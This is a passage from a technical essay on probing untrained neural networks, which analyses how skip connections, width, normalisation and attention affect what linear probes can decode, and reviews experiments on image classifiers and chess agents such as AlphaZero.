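The second figure can be explained by counting paths through the network. At each of the 20 blocks the signal can take the skip connection or the branch, so there are 2²⁰ paths. With α = 1 they all contribute equally to the squared size on average, and only one of them avoids every branch. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, use a similar count to measure a network's effective depth. If the two routes have equal weight in every block, a path passes through half of the branches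 on average. That fits the table, where α = 1 roughly halves the effective depth. With α² = 1/L, the average path passes through only about one branch, however many blocks the network has.

The direct path is not the only one that carries linear information, because a ReLU is partly linear. For a single plain layer,

f(ρ) = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + …

If the inputs are spread evenly over a space of many dimensions, these terms divide up the squared size of the layer's output. A share of 1/π, or 32 per cent, is the same for every input, half is linear in the input, and the remaining 18 per cent comes from products of two or more input values. The same expansion works for a deep network. The constant share is the correlation in the table above, because for unrelated inputs all the later terms vanish. The linear share is the slope of the whole chain of rules at ρ = 0, which is the product of the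 slopes of its steps. A plain layer has the slope 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, and a layer with a skip connection has the weighted average of this slope and 1. For 20 layers, the shares are:

| Network | Same for every input | Linear in the input | Nonlinear in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connection | 94.8% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| α = 1 | 85.8% | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| α² = 1/20 | 25% | 64% | 11% |

The figure of one in a million greatly understates what a probe can use when α = 1. The linear share is 4.6 per cent, and nearly all of it has passed through some of the branches.

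The constant column does little harm, since a probe's intercept can subtract anything that is the same for every input. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, object to correlation as a measure for a related reason. Adding a fixed number to every input value makes all inputs more correlated, but it doesn't affect a network that begins by subtracting the average. Their nonlinearity coefficient instead measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, relative to how much the output varies overall. It is 1 for a linear function and larger for more nonlinear ones.

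For the three networks in the table, this coefficient is 1/√(1 − c), where c is the constant share. It is 4.4 without skip connections, 2.6 with α = 1 and 1.15 with α² = 1/20. For a single ReLU layer, the formula gives 1.21, which matches the value Philipp and Carbonell report. Philipp and Carbonell also measured the coefficient in 750 randomly designed, fully connected networks before training, and they found that networks with skip connections tended to have lower values. These lower values agree with the low complexity that Teney and colleagues found using quite different measures.

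"Less nonlinear" means that nonlinear combinations make up a smaller share of the variation, excluding the constant part. That share is 84 per cent in the plain network, 68 per cent with α = 1 and 15 per cent with α² = 1/20. But nonlinear combinations' share of the total squared size, which includes the constant part, more than doubles when we add skip connections, because less of the signal becomes constant.

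### Why a small share can be enough

A linear probe can multiply a faint signal by a large weight. If the activations contain the concept at a thousandth of its original size and nothing else interferes, a weight of 1,000 gives an R² of 1. In networks with skip connections, the other parts of the activations are also fixed functions of the input, so a probe with enough units and examples can learn to cancel much of the interference.

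*Stable ResNet* shows that in infinitely wide networks with skip connections, a linear readout from any layer can represent every function that a readout from the previous layer can. Depth therefore never makes a decodable concept undecodable in this idealised setting.

A small share of the original input can make the concept much harder to decode in practice. The earlier guarantee for random features requires a width proportional to B², where B measures the size of the readout weights the concept needs. If the original input's share of the squared size is one in a million, and the probe can use only that share, B² is a million times larger than it was at the start.

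Regularisation has a similar effect, and a small calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose a concept z with a variance of 1 appears in the activations only as sz, in a direction of its own, where s² is its share. A ridge probe trained on n examples, with a penalty λ on its squared weight, reaches

R² = 1 − [ λ / (ns² + λ) ]².

With 100,000 examples, λ = 1 and s² = 0.37, the R² is almost 1. If s² falls to 1/1,048,576, the R² drops to 0.17, but reducing the penalty λ to 0.001 brings it back above 0.999. The information was present at both values of s², but at the smaller value the larger penalty kept the probe from using most of it. The fixed penalty had a similar effect when Kutluozen and colleagues probed an untrained vision model.

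The calculation assumes that researchers rescale the activations to a standard size before fitting the probe, as they often do. Without rescaling, the original input keeps its full size, but the values around it become about a thousand times larger over 20 layers with α = 1. Small relative errors in the readout weights then matter a great deal, and a probe fitted on few examples cannot estimate the weights precisely enough to cancel those larger values.

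Numerical precision also limits what the probe can recover. In this network, an original value is about 1/1,024 the size of the sum that contains it. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, which leaves about 14 for the original value. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in large models, has only eight, so rounding errors are larger than the original value. The probe can still recover some information about the input by averaging over many units, but it can no longer recover the input exactly.

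Yang and Schoenholz report that the numbers in their unscaled ReLU networks overflowed after around 100 layers. With the weights they used, the squared size grows by a factor of 2.27 per layer and at layer 108 reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number that single precision can represent.

### Different predictions for different concepts

Skip connections and width help a probe on an untrained network decode different concepts. A skip connection preserves concepts that were already linearly decodable from its input. Width and nonlinearity give the probe new combinations of the input to use, as random features do.

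Material balance on a chessboard is a linear function of the input, so skip connections should keep it readable in deep random layers. A wide plain network might also preserve it, but the network's linear share is 0.8 per cent after 20 layers, so the probe would need more examples and a weaker penalty. The bishop pair is an intermediate case. Skip connections alone should help a linear classifier detect it, but a linear regression also needs nonlinear units.

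The direct path alone doesn't help a probe decode "exactly one side still has its queen". When the four cases are equally common, a linear regression would score zero even on a perfect copy of the input at layer 20. The probe depends entirely on combinations formed by the branches, so the network needs enough units. Very weak branches may make the concept harder to decode, because these combinations are then only a small part of the activations.

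Neither mechanism computes a concept that requires many steps, such as checkmate, but both can supply simpler features that correlate with it. Hammersborg and Strümke's explanation of their untrained agent's scores is therefore plausible. Skip connections could directly explain the scores for material advantage, and could explain those for mate threats to the extent that mate threats correlate with material.

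If this account is right, the effect of a design change should depend on the concept. Removing skip connections from a deep random network should lower probe accuracy most for linear concepts, and widening the network should raise it most for low-order combinations. If both changes affected all concepts equally, that would count against the account.

### What weakens the path

In the equations so far, nothing touches the running sum between additions. Real networks often interrupt it.

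AlphaZero applies a ReLU after each addition. If a unit has the value 0.5 and the branch adds −0.8, the ReLU sets the sum to zero and the 0.5 is lost. Positive sums pass through unchanged, so the damage is small unless the branch is strong. The skip path starts after the first block, so it carries that block's output rather than the board. The full input has 119 numbers per square, which cover the current position, the previous seven and details such as castling rights. The first block outputs 256 numbers per square, so most linear information should still be recoverable.

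Image classifiers usually reduce the resolution several times. Where ResNet-50 does this, an unchanged copy would no longer fit, so the skip connection contains a layer of weights, which are random in an untrained network. This layer takes only every second position in each direction, so it drops three quarters of the positions. AlphaZero avoids this loss because it keeps all 64 squares throughout.

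Reducing the number of units also loses information. Like the linear random features discussed earlier, a random projection from D inputs to r units keeps on average only r/D of a linear concept's variance. Later layers cannot linearly recover what the projection removed, although nonlinear features computed before the projection may preserve some of it.

Average pooling replaces the values at all positions with their mean. Applied to the chess input, it would preserve the number of pieces of each type, and so the material balance, but remove all information about where the pieces stand. The skip path therefore survives pooling for some concepts and not others, so knowing that a network has skip connections is not enough to predict a probe's score.

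### Normalisation

Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size. They can protect the skip path or damage it, depending on their placement. If each branch normalises its input and the running sum itself is left unnormalised, every branch adds the same amount to the sum's squared size, which then grows in equal steps instead of doubling. After 20 additions, the original input's share of the squared size is 1/21, or nearly 5 per cent, compared with one in a million when the squared size doubles each time.

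Batch normalisation also subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs, which removes the part that is the same for every input. In a plain network without this constant part, each ReLU layer keeps only 73 per cent of the linear share, so after 20 layers just 0.2 per cent of the squared size is linear in the input. If the same layers are branches beside a skip connection, the linear share after 20 blocks is 48 per cent, and the skip connection accounts for nearly all of what a linear probe could read of the original input. The 0.2 and 48 per cent figures assume very wide layers, evenly spread inputs and one ReLU per block.

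Philipp and Carbonell measured the same build-up of nonlinearity in plain networks. A 49-layer ReLU network with batch normalisation had a nonlinearity coefficient of 7,376. Rescaling also does not stop different units from computing nearly the same thing. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand cite a proof that in a random linear network, batch normalisation preserves at least the square root of the full number of independent directions, or 16 at width 256. The proof does not extend to nonlinear networks.

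During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses stored values, which common software initially sets to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Researchers normally switch a network to evaluation mode before probing. If they do this with an untrained baseline, batch normalisation has practically no effect, and the activations grow as if those layers were not there.

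Dropout randomly switches off units during training. If it stays on during probing, the probe receives different activations for identical positions. By the rule that Pretorius and colleagues derive, a plain ReLU network that keeps half of its units at random drives the activations for every pair of inputs, including two runs on the same input, towards a correlation of about 0.22.

### Attention and rank collapse

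Transformers can also lose differences between inputs through their attention layers, which compute each word's new activation vector as a weighted average over the words in the text. Small random weights make the attention nearly uniform, so every word receives almost the same average. If nothing else were added, the words would be nearly indistinguishable after one layer.

This is called rank collapse, because the table of activations, with one row per word, approaches a rank-one table in which all rows are the same. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, proved that a network with only attention layers converges to this state doubly exponentially with depth, so the differences between rows shrink faster and faster. Skip connections can prevent the collapse, and the nonlinear layers between the attention layers can slow it.

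The effect of the skip connection is easiest to see when attention is exactly uniform. Each layer then adds the same transformed average to every word, so the difference between any two words never changes. Only the common part grows. With 100 unrelated words and α = 1, the common part starts at 1 per cent of the squared size and doubles with each layer. After 12 layers, the part specific to each word is unchanged but makes up only 2.4 per cent of the total squared size.

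In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci and colleagues (2022) showed that rank collapse at initialisation makes the training signal vanish for the weights that determine attention, and that scaling the branches according to depth prevents this. Skip connections are the usual way to avoid the collapse, but in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, He and colleagues (2023) trained transformers without them by starting from attention patterns in which each word attends mainly to itself.

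Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. This is consistent with the results above, because two vectors can differ and still be too close together for a regularized probe, or a computer with limited precision, to separate.

For probing, it matters whether the concept describes the probed word or an earlier one. A word's own properties, such as its identity, are in its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the input, and the residual stream carries them upwards at that word's position. A probe at the last word relies on attention to bring it information about earlier words. If attention is uniform over 100 words, an earlier word's contribution arrives at a hundredth of its original size, mixed with the same fraction of every other word. A linear probe may still detect that the text contains a particular word, but uniform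 averaging removes the word's position unless the embedding included it.

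## Controlled experiments on width, depth and skip connections

If the theory is right, widening an untrained network should mainly help a linear probe decode low-order combinations of the input, and adding skip connections should mainly help it decode concepts that are already linear in the input. A full test would vary width and skip connections separately, keep all weights random and probe for different kinds of concept. Several experiments have each done part of this test.

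### Width alone

Kutluozen and colleagues varied the width of an untrained network in a simulation, where they knew what there was to decode. Each example begins as two hidden numbers, z1 and z2, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fixed random map turns them into 256 values of the form cos(w·z + b), and the network receives only these values. The network has a layer of h ReLU units followed by a linear layer with h outputs. A ridge regression probe predicts z1 and z2 from those outputs. They fitted the probe on 8,000 examples and scored it on 2,000, at widths from 4 to 1,024 and with three random draws of the weights.

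With random weights, the probe's R² rises smoothly with width and comes close to 1 at about 100 units. Kutluozen and colleagues call this score forward R², to distinguish it from a regression in the opposite direction, from the concepts to the activations. When they trained the same network to output z1 and z2, forward R² was about 1 at every width, even with four units. Above about 100 units, forward R² therefore no longer distinguishes the trained network from the random one.

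The design of the simulation helps to explain why as few as a hundred random units are enough. The 256 cosines are random features of z1 and z2. When Kutluozen and colleagues projected the cosines onto two suitable directions, a linear function of z1 and z2 explained 90 per cent of the variance in the resulting pair of numbers. A linear probe on the network's input could therefore already recover most of z1 and z2. The random layers only have to pass on enough of the input, and a layer of four units can pass on at most four numbers. Training adjusts the weights so that those four are the right ones, whereas a random layer needs many more units to include the right directions by chance.

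The simulation is therefore good evidence that width preserves concepts through random layers, but weaker evidence that random nonlinear units make new concepts decodable, as they do with XOR. Running the same network without its ReLU would separate the two effects.

Alain and Bengio came close to such a comparison in 2016, when they placed probes before and after every operation in a small digit classifier. The classifier has two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no skip connections. Before training, the probes improved mostly at the first ReLU rather than at the linear convolution before it. This agrees with Amid and colleagues' findings on random linear projections. But Alain and Bengio tried only one architecture, so their result does not show how the improvement depends on width.

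Kutluozen and colleagues also tested whether the probe's readout works outside the range of examples used to fit it. They fitted the probe on pairs less than 0.8 from the centre of the square and scored it on pairs further out. At 1,024 units, R² on these outer pairs was about 0.89 for the untrained network and 1.00 for the one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both networks had an ordinary forward R² of 1.00. The untrained network's readout was accurate within the range used to fit the probe but less accurate outside it.

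### Width relative to the input

The simulation has only two underlying quantities, whereas images have many more. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of its own input each layer of an image classifier preserves. They examined nine networks trained on ImageNet photographs, including AlexNet and VGG16, which have no skip connections, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have them.

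A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. Spiridonov and colleagues sampled one patch per image from 40,000 images for fitting and 8,000 for scoring. They fitted a linear regression to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output for that patch. The layer's recoverability is the R² of this reconstruction on the held-out patches. They then gave the layer random weights and repeated the measurement on the same patches.

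Random layers did about as well as trained ones, and often better. Spiridonov and colleagues tested 13 networks, including four trained on CIFAR photographs, and average recoverability was lower with trained weights in 10 of them. The change from random to trained weights ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-50 it was −0.003, and they consider differences below about 0.01 too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder.

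These small differences result from larger changes that partly cancel. A layer's weight matrix can be described by a set of directions (its singular vectors) and a strength for each direction (its singular values). Giving a random layer the trained directions raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Giving it the trained strengths lowered recoverability in all 13, and so did adjusting the random units to be active as often as the trained ones. In ResNet-50, these three changes had effects of +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022. Training appears to point the filters towards directions in which the input varies, but also to favour some of those directions over others.

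Recoverability depended most consistently on the layer's width relative to the variety in its input. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many directions it takes to cover 98 per cent of the variance of a layer's input patches, and divided this by the number of output channels. If the ratio is below 1, the trained layer's recoverability is close to 1, however deep the layer is. The clearest example comes from four trained layers of ResNet-50, each of which turns a patch of 1,152 numbers into 128:

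| Directions per output channel | Recoverability (R²) |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

By raw count, all four layers compress their input ninefold, but the number of directions the patches occupy differs between layers. Ghorbani and colleagues hoped that the size a random layer needs would depend on this effective dimension. The table gives some support for this, although it concerns reconstruction by trained layers.

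In this study, only the probed layer has random weights and every layer before it is trained, so the random layers are not an untrained baseline. The earlier layers' training affects the score. In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.75 when it was trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two versions was 0.124 with trained weights in the probed layer and 0.123 with random ones, so it must come almost entirely from the inputs that earlier layers supplied.

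Reconstructing a patch is also different from decoding a concept. If recoverability is exactly 1, any linear function of the patch remains linearly decodable. At 0.85, a concept could be intact, or it could lie wholly in the missing 15 per cent, particularly if it depends on a small detail that adds little to the variance. And Spiridonov and colleagues measured only what passes through each layer, not what a skip connection carries around it.

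### Frozen random layers between trained ones

In *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?*, Coil and Cheney varied width, depth and skip connections over a wide range, but in partly trained networks. They built fully connected image classifiers from blocks of three layers, freezing the middle layer of each block at its random initial weights and training the other two. For each setting, they made 25 of these networks and 25 of the same shape with every layer trained.

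After training, they fitted a linear classifier to each hidden layer by least squares to predict the image's class. They measured linear separability by the classifier's accuracy on test images. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The probes tested only for the classes that the networks were trained to recognise.

On both CIFAR datasets, average separability rose as the basic width increased from 32 to 1,024 units. (Each frozen layer was twice the basic width.) Networks with frozen layers had higher separability than fully trained ones at widths of 64 units and above, but lower separability at 32 units. Coil and Cheney conclude that freezing helps only when a network has more capacity than it needs.

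The evidence for that reversal is weak. They describe the fully trained networks' advantage in test accuracy at 32 units as significant, but their figures for CIFAR-10 are 43.9 and 43.6 per cent (p = 0.74). On CIFAR-100 the figures are 15.1 and 13.4 per cent (p = 0.049), which is still above their significance threshold of 0.01. On MNIST, freezing gave no benefit at any width. With 128 units, for example, accuracy was 97.4 per cent with frozen layers and 97.7 per cent without.

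Coil and Cheney tested a popular explanation for the benefits of frozen layers, which is that a random nonlinear layer spreads the data over more dimensions and so, by Cover's theorem, makes classes easier to separate. They varied the width of the frozen layers from a quarter of the basic width to 32 times that width. Larger frozen layers generally had higher separability, until the networks became so large that they often failed to train. But separability also rose from the first trained layer to the frozen layer after it when the frozen layer was the smaller of the two, which an expansion into more dimensions cannot explain.

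They conclude that Cover's theorem is at most part of the explanation, and suspect that freezing layers regularises the networks or makes the training problem smoother. Their accuracy figures support the first idea. Cover's theorem concerns how easily a classifier can fit its training points, but at the basic width of 256, the networks with frozen layers had lower training accuracy than the fully trained ones, at 85.2 per cent against 88.2. Their accuracy on new images was slightly higher, at 46.3 per cent against 45.6. Batch normalisation, which also has a regularising effect, removed this advantage. With it, the fully trained networks reached 51.5 per cent and those with frozen layers 50.8.

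Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Coil and Cheney froze a random half of the individual weights in every layer, which adds no dimensions. After three passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, these networks had a test accuracy of 42.4 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for networks with no frozen weights. Freezing whole layers gave 42.6 per cent.

The trained layers are the main difficulty in using these results to judge what is decodable before training. In the basic CIFAR-10 network, only about 19 per cent of the weights stayed at their random values. Coil and Cheney suggest that a trained layer in front of a frozen one learns to produce outputs that the frozen layer's particular random weights separate well. A high probe score on the frozen layer would then reflect training, even though that layer's own weights never changed.

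In one arrangement, both frozen layers were at the front of the network, with no trained layer before them, so the probes on those two layers measured untrained features. Networks with this arrangement had lower separability than the others. Freezing lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only in this arrangement, from 46.9 to 43.8 per cent. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy from 98.0 to 92.4 per cent.

The size of those front layers may be part of the reason. The first frozen layer reduces an image's 3,072 pixel values to 512 random features, whereas Amid and colleagues used six times as many to outperform the pixels. The networks with frozen front layers also fitted their CIFAR-10 training images better than the fully trained networks did, with 95.0 per cent accuracy against 88.2, even though they were worse at recognising new images.

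### Depth with and without skip connections

Coil and Cheney also varied the number of blocks from one to eight, which gives 3 to 24 hidden layers, and repeated the experiment with skip connections for two blocks or more. Their skip connection takes the output of a block's first layer and adds it to the weighted sums in the first layer of the next block, just before the ReLU. It therefore bypasses the frozen layer and the trained layer that follows it. The average test accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, were:

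| Hidden layers | Frozen, no skips | All trained, no skips | Frozen, skips | All trained, skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 45.4 |
| 9 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| 12 | 47.4 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 43.7 |
| 15 | 46.9 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 42.2 |
| 18 | 43.4 | 17.6 | 44.3 | 40.8 |
| 21 | 30.3 | 11.8 | 44.0 | 39.5 |
| 24 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 43.1 | 38.3 |

In networks of up to 12 layers, skip connections made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. The deepest networks learned only with skip connections. Without them, networks with 24 fully trained layers averaged 10 per cent accuracy, which means that essentially none of the 25 networks learned anything useful.

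Linear separability tended to fall from the early layers to the late ones in networks without skip connections. This downward trend disappeared in networks with skip connections, but separability rose and fell within each block. In networks with frozen layers, it jumped at the first layer of a block, peaked in the frozen layer and collapsed in the last layer. The jump occurs exactly where the skip connection delivers its copy of the earlier activations, as we would expect if the skip path carries class information past layers that would otherwise degrade it.

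However, skip connections also improve training, and a network that has learned its task will have more separable classes than one that has not. In the deeper networks, the comparison mixes this effect with the effect of whatever the skip path preserves directly. Probing untrained networks of the same shapes would have separated the two effects with little extra work, because a probe does not need the network to have learned anything.

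Coil and Cheney changed one architectural setting at a time and list this as a limitation. They combined skip connections with different depths but not with different widths, so their results cannot show whether a wide network benefits less from skip connections than a narrow one.

### Counting linear regions

Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, compared completely untrained networks by counting their linear regions, but did not fit probes. The output of a ReLU network is a fixed linear function of the input as long as changes in the input do not switch any unit on or off. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which one such function applies. The function bends at the boundary between two regions, where some unit switches on or off.

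Joyce and Verschelde developed an algorithm that finds every region exactly, which is practical only for very small networks. They examined six architectures with three to six layers and four to six units per layer. For each, they drew 50 random networks with skip connections and 50 without. The average counts for four of the six were:

| Layers | Units per layer | With skips | Without skips |
|---|---|---|---|
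| 3 | 4 | 52.3 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 137.6 | 115.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 96.7 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 206.8 | 117.7 |

Skip connections increased the number of regions by 19 to 81 per cent in all six architectures, and every difference was statistically significant. Joyce and Verschelde conclude that skip connections make a network "inherently more expressive", even before training. They suggest that the boundaries of a layer with a skip connection depend on the outputs of two earlier layers, which makes the boundaries more likely to cut through existing regions.

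The networks' small size may also be partly responsible. With random weights and no biases, each unit is off for about half of all inputs, so all four units in a layer are off for about one input in 16. In a plain network, every later layer then receives only zeros and cannot separate those inputs. Over five layers, this would affect about 28 per cent of inputs. A skip connection can carry a signal around the layer that is off. With 256 units per layer, all of them would almost never be off for the same input, so this advantage would disappear at ordinary widths.

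This result is compatible with the finding by Teney and colleagues that skip connections make random networks simpler, because the two measures differ. A count of regions includes every bend, however slight, whereas Teney and colleagues measured the overall shape of the function. A function can have hundreds of slight bends and still be almost flat.

More regions therefore do not mean that a probe can decode more concepts. A concept that is linear in the input, such as material balance, needs only one region. A probe on the last layer of the six-layer network has only six adjustable numbers, a weight for each of the five units and an offset, so it cannot be fitted separately to each of 207 regions. A concept such as XOR does require the function to bend, but a few bends in the right places are enough.

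In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, 2,000 test points fell into an average of 1,988 different regions of the trained network with 1,024 units. Nearly every point therefore had its own linear function, but a single linear function of z1 and z2 still explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the activations.

In a similar case, Joyce and Verschelde trained classifiers with three layers of 32 units on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images and counted how many of the 10,000 test images shared a region with any training image. The average was 4.1 with a skip connection and 7.3 without, so the skip connection seems to have divided the images more finely. Both kinds of network classified 39.0 per cent of the test images correctly.

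### Where a skip connection starts and how strong it is

An early experiment by Alain and Bengio shows why it is too coarse to describe an architecture only as having skip connections or not, as researchers often do. They built a network for MNIST with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units, deliberately making it too deep to train normally. They then added a single skip connection that bypassed the first half of the layers.

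The network could now learn, but their probes showed that it did so without using its first half. The weights there were not zero, yet no useful signal passed through. This fits the theory that activations for different inputs become nearly the same in deep plain networks. The skip connection carried the input directly to the second half but did not help the 64 layers it bypassed.

The strength of the connection matters too, and in trained networks a weaker one can be better. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, a paper presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, studied masked autoencoders. These networks learn from unlabelled images by reconstructing parts that have been hidden from them. An encoder turns the visible parts into activations, and a decoder uses those activations to fill in the rest. Zhang and colleagues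 changed the encoder's skip connections to

x(new) = c × x(old) + f(x(old)),

where f is the computation of the layer and c falls steadily from 1 at the start of the encoder to 0.6 at the end. A linear probe for the classes of ImageNet then improved from 67.8 to 72.7 per cent accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the class of the training images with the most similar activations, improved much more, from 27.4 to 63.9 per cent.

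They argue that an ordinary skip connection keeps adding early-layer features to the later layers, so fine image detail displaces the more abstract features that help to identify objects. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best results came when the product of the weights c over the whole encoder was between 0.001 and 0.01, so very little of the original input arrived by the direct path.

Weakening the skip connections improved the masked autoencoder only when Zhang and colleagues also added separate connections from the encoder to the decoder. A masked autoencoder still has to reproduce fine detail, and the added connections carry this detail around the last encoder layer. Probe accuracy on the 100 classes was 83.6 per cent with the added connections and 61.5 per cent without them, compared with 76.5 per cent for the standard design.

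Their experiments with U-ViT, an image-generating network that already has long connections between its two halves, give a cleaner comparison. Weakening its ordinary skip connections raised probe accuracy from 72.8 to 76.1 per cent on 100 ImageNet classes and from 62.5 to 66.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. These gains are smaller, but they suggest that the weakening itself helps.

These results are consistent with the account of skip connections in untrained networks. An object's class is far from a linear function of the pixels, so a copy of the pixels is of little use to a class probe. When a skip connection is weakened, training can replace some of the copied input with more useful features. Random weights have no tendency to do this, so in an untrained network a weaker skip connection should make concepts that are linear in the input harder to decode. Zhang and colleagues probed only for classes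 and only after training, so they did not test this prediction.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies width and skip connections independently in fully untrained networks and then probes for named concepts. Hammersborg and Strümke, for example, attribute the high probe scores of an untrained chess agent to its size and skip connections together. Measuring how much each contributes would require varying them separately.

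Chess would suit such an experiment because it offers concepts of known difficulty: material balance, the bishop pair, whether exactly one side still has its queen, and whether a checkmate is available. The experiment could combine four widths between 32 and 2,048 units, three depths, and three kinds of connection (no skip, an ordinary skip, and a skip beside branches that weaken with depth). That would make 36 architectures. With 25 random draws of each, the experiment would need 900 networks, but only the probes would have to be trained.

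A wider layer also gives the probe more activations. Researchers could check how much this matters by fitting each probe twice, once on the whole layer and once on 32 units chosen at random. In the first layer of a fully connected network, 32 units from a wide layer are statistically the same as a layer of 32 units if both use the same scale of weights, so any benefit of width there must come from the number of activations. In later layers, the width of the earlier layers could also improve the probe's results on the 32 units.

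The probe's penalty would need separate tuning for each network, because the size of the activations depends on the kind of skip connection. Repeating the fits with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 positions would also be useful, since a skip connection may matter most when the probe has too few examples to detect a weak signal.

The choice of positions matters as much as the choice of networks. For the queens, the four combinations should be equally common. For checkmate, each position with a mate available should be paired with one that has the same pieces but no mate available, so that a probe cannot score well just by detecting which side has more material.

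## Untrained baselines in game-playing networks

Hammersborg and Strümke probed chess agents to show which concepts they acquire in training, and detected two of these concepts in one agent before it had played a game. They trained two convolutional networks from random weights, using only games the networks played against themselves. The smaller agent plays Silverman chess on a 4×5 board and trained for 100 rounds of 250 games. The larger one plays Los Alamos chess on a 6×6 board and trained for 400 rounds of 500 games.

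They probed every layer, at many points in training, for four concepts: whether the player has a material advantage, whether a checkmate is available, whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, and whether the player is in check. For each concept they collected 250,000 positions where it held and 250,000 where it did not, from games between agents at all stages of training. They trained logistic probes with an L1 penalty on 80 per cent of these positions and scored them on the other 20 per cent, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

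In the smaller agent, material advantage became decodable first, followed by the threat to the queen after about 30 rounds and mate threats after about 50. Check remained hard to detect throughout. In the larger agent, material advantage and mate threats were detectable from the start. Hammersborg and Strümke write that this is "likely due to the residual connections combined with the increased model size". They add that networks with residual connections, also called skip connections, are more likely to maintain information from the data throughout, "albeit unintentionally".

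### What differed between the two agents

The two agents differ in too many ways for the comparison to test this explanation. The larger agent plays on a bigger board and has 64 filters per layer instead of 32, more initial convolutional layers, and skip connections, which the smaller one lacks. Its test positions also come from a different game. Hammersborg and Strümke did not remove the skip connections from the larger agent, widen the smaller one, or report results for a probe on the raw board.

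The difference in size between the two agents is smaller relative to the size of their boards. If the layers keep the board's shape, as AlphaZero's do, each layer has 640 activations in the smaller agent and 2,304 in the larger. Twelve grids of piece locations take 240 bits on the small board and 432 on the large one. The larger agent therefore has twice as many activations per input bit (5.3 against 2.7), but almost the same number per pair of bits (0.025 against 0.022). For concepts that depend on combinations of pieces, its random layers have hardly more capacity than the smaller agent's.

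Material advantage does not depend on combinations of piece locations, so a probe will decode it if the random layers preserve those locations, which skip connections help them do. The smaller agent's result is harder to explain, because a shallow plain network should also preserve the locations. According to the calculation for very wide plain ReLU networks, about half of the variation in the activations is still linear in the input after three random layers.

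The probe's penalty is a possible reason. Hammersborg and Strümke fixed it at 0.01 for both agents. They used TensorFlow, whose usual interface is Keras. With Keras's default starting weights, each plain ReLU layer roughly halves the squared size of the signal. A probe on a later layer would then need larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Skip connections prevent this shrinking. If the agents started from these defaults, the larger agent's skip connections may have helped mainly by keeping the activations large enough for this probe.

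A preserved copy of the board is not enough to detect mate threats, so either the random layers formed useful combinations or the probe relied on a simpler cue. The results for check suggest a simpler cue. A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, whereas an available mate requires a move that creates such an attack and leaves no escape. Random features good enough to identify mates should therefore identify checks at least as well, but early in training the probes detected check only weakly in both agents.

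Material is the obvious candidate for a cue that the probe could use. Suppose that the side that might have a mate is ahead in 75 per cent of the positions with a mate and 50 per cent of those without. A probe that detects only who is ahead would then classify 62.5 per cent of positions correctly and score 0.25. The games included weak agents and added noise, so large material differences must have been common. Hammersborg and Strümke balanced the number of positions with and without a mate, but not the material in them. They define the concept once as "Checkmate is available" and elsewhere as the opponent being able to mate the player. Material would be a cue under either definition, but with the sign reversed.

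Probes fitted to random labels scored about 0 in every layer. But such probes should score 0 on held-out positions whether or not the network is trained, so this check cannot show whether training or architecture made a concept decodable.

### AlphaZero before training

McGrath and colleagues included two controls in their study of AlphaZero. They fitted the same kind of probe to the network's input, and they fitted probes to predict random numbers. They explain the first control by noting that even an untrained network gives the probe many more values to work with than the input does. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 values, and each block outputs 16,384.

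Their main plots also include an untrained baseline, since the grid for each concept shows the score at every layer and at a series of training steps, starting with the random weights. The score for Stockfish's full evaluation is very low early on, begins to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeds an R² of 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards. Scores for many other concepts begin to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results. This is good evidence that training increased how well a sparse linear probe can decode these concepts.

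As described earlier, the sparse probes could predict each side's piece count from the untrained AlphaZero network, but not the difference between the two. This suggests that size and skip connections aren't enough to make material advantage easy to decode, since AlphaZero has skip connections and four times as many filters as the 6-by-6 agent.

McGrath and colleagues blame the probes' sparse penalty, and their choice of positions could make that penalty much more damaging. The positions came from human games, where the two sides usually lose pieces at a similar rate, so their piece counts fall together. Suppose the counts have a correlation of 0.95. The variance of their difference is then only a tenth of the variance of one count. If a probe predicts each count with an R² of 0.95 and the two errors are independent, the difference between its predictions has an R² of 0. A slightly inaccurate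 copy of the board would therefore be enough to predict each count well, but not the difference between them.

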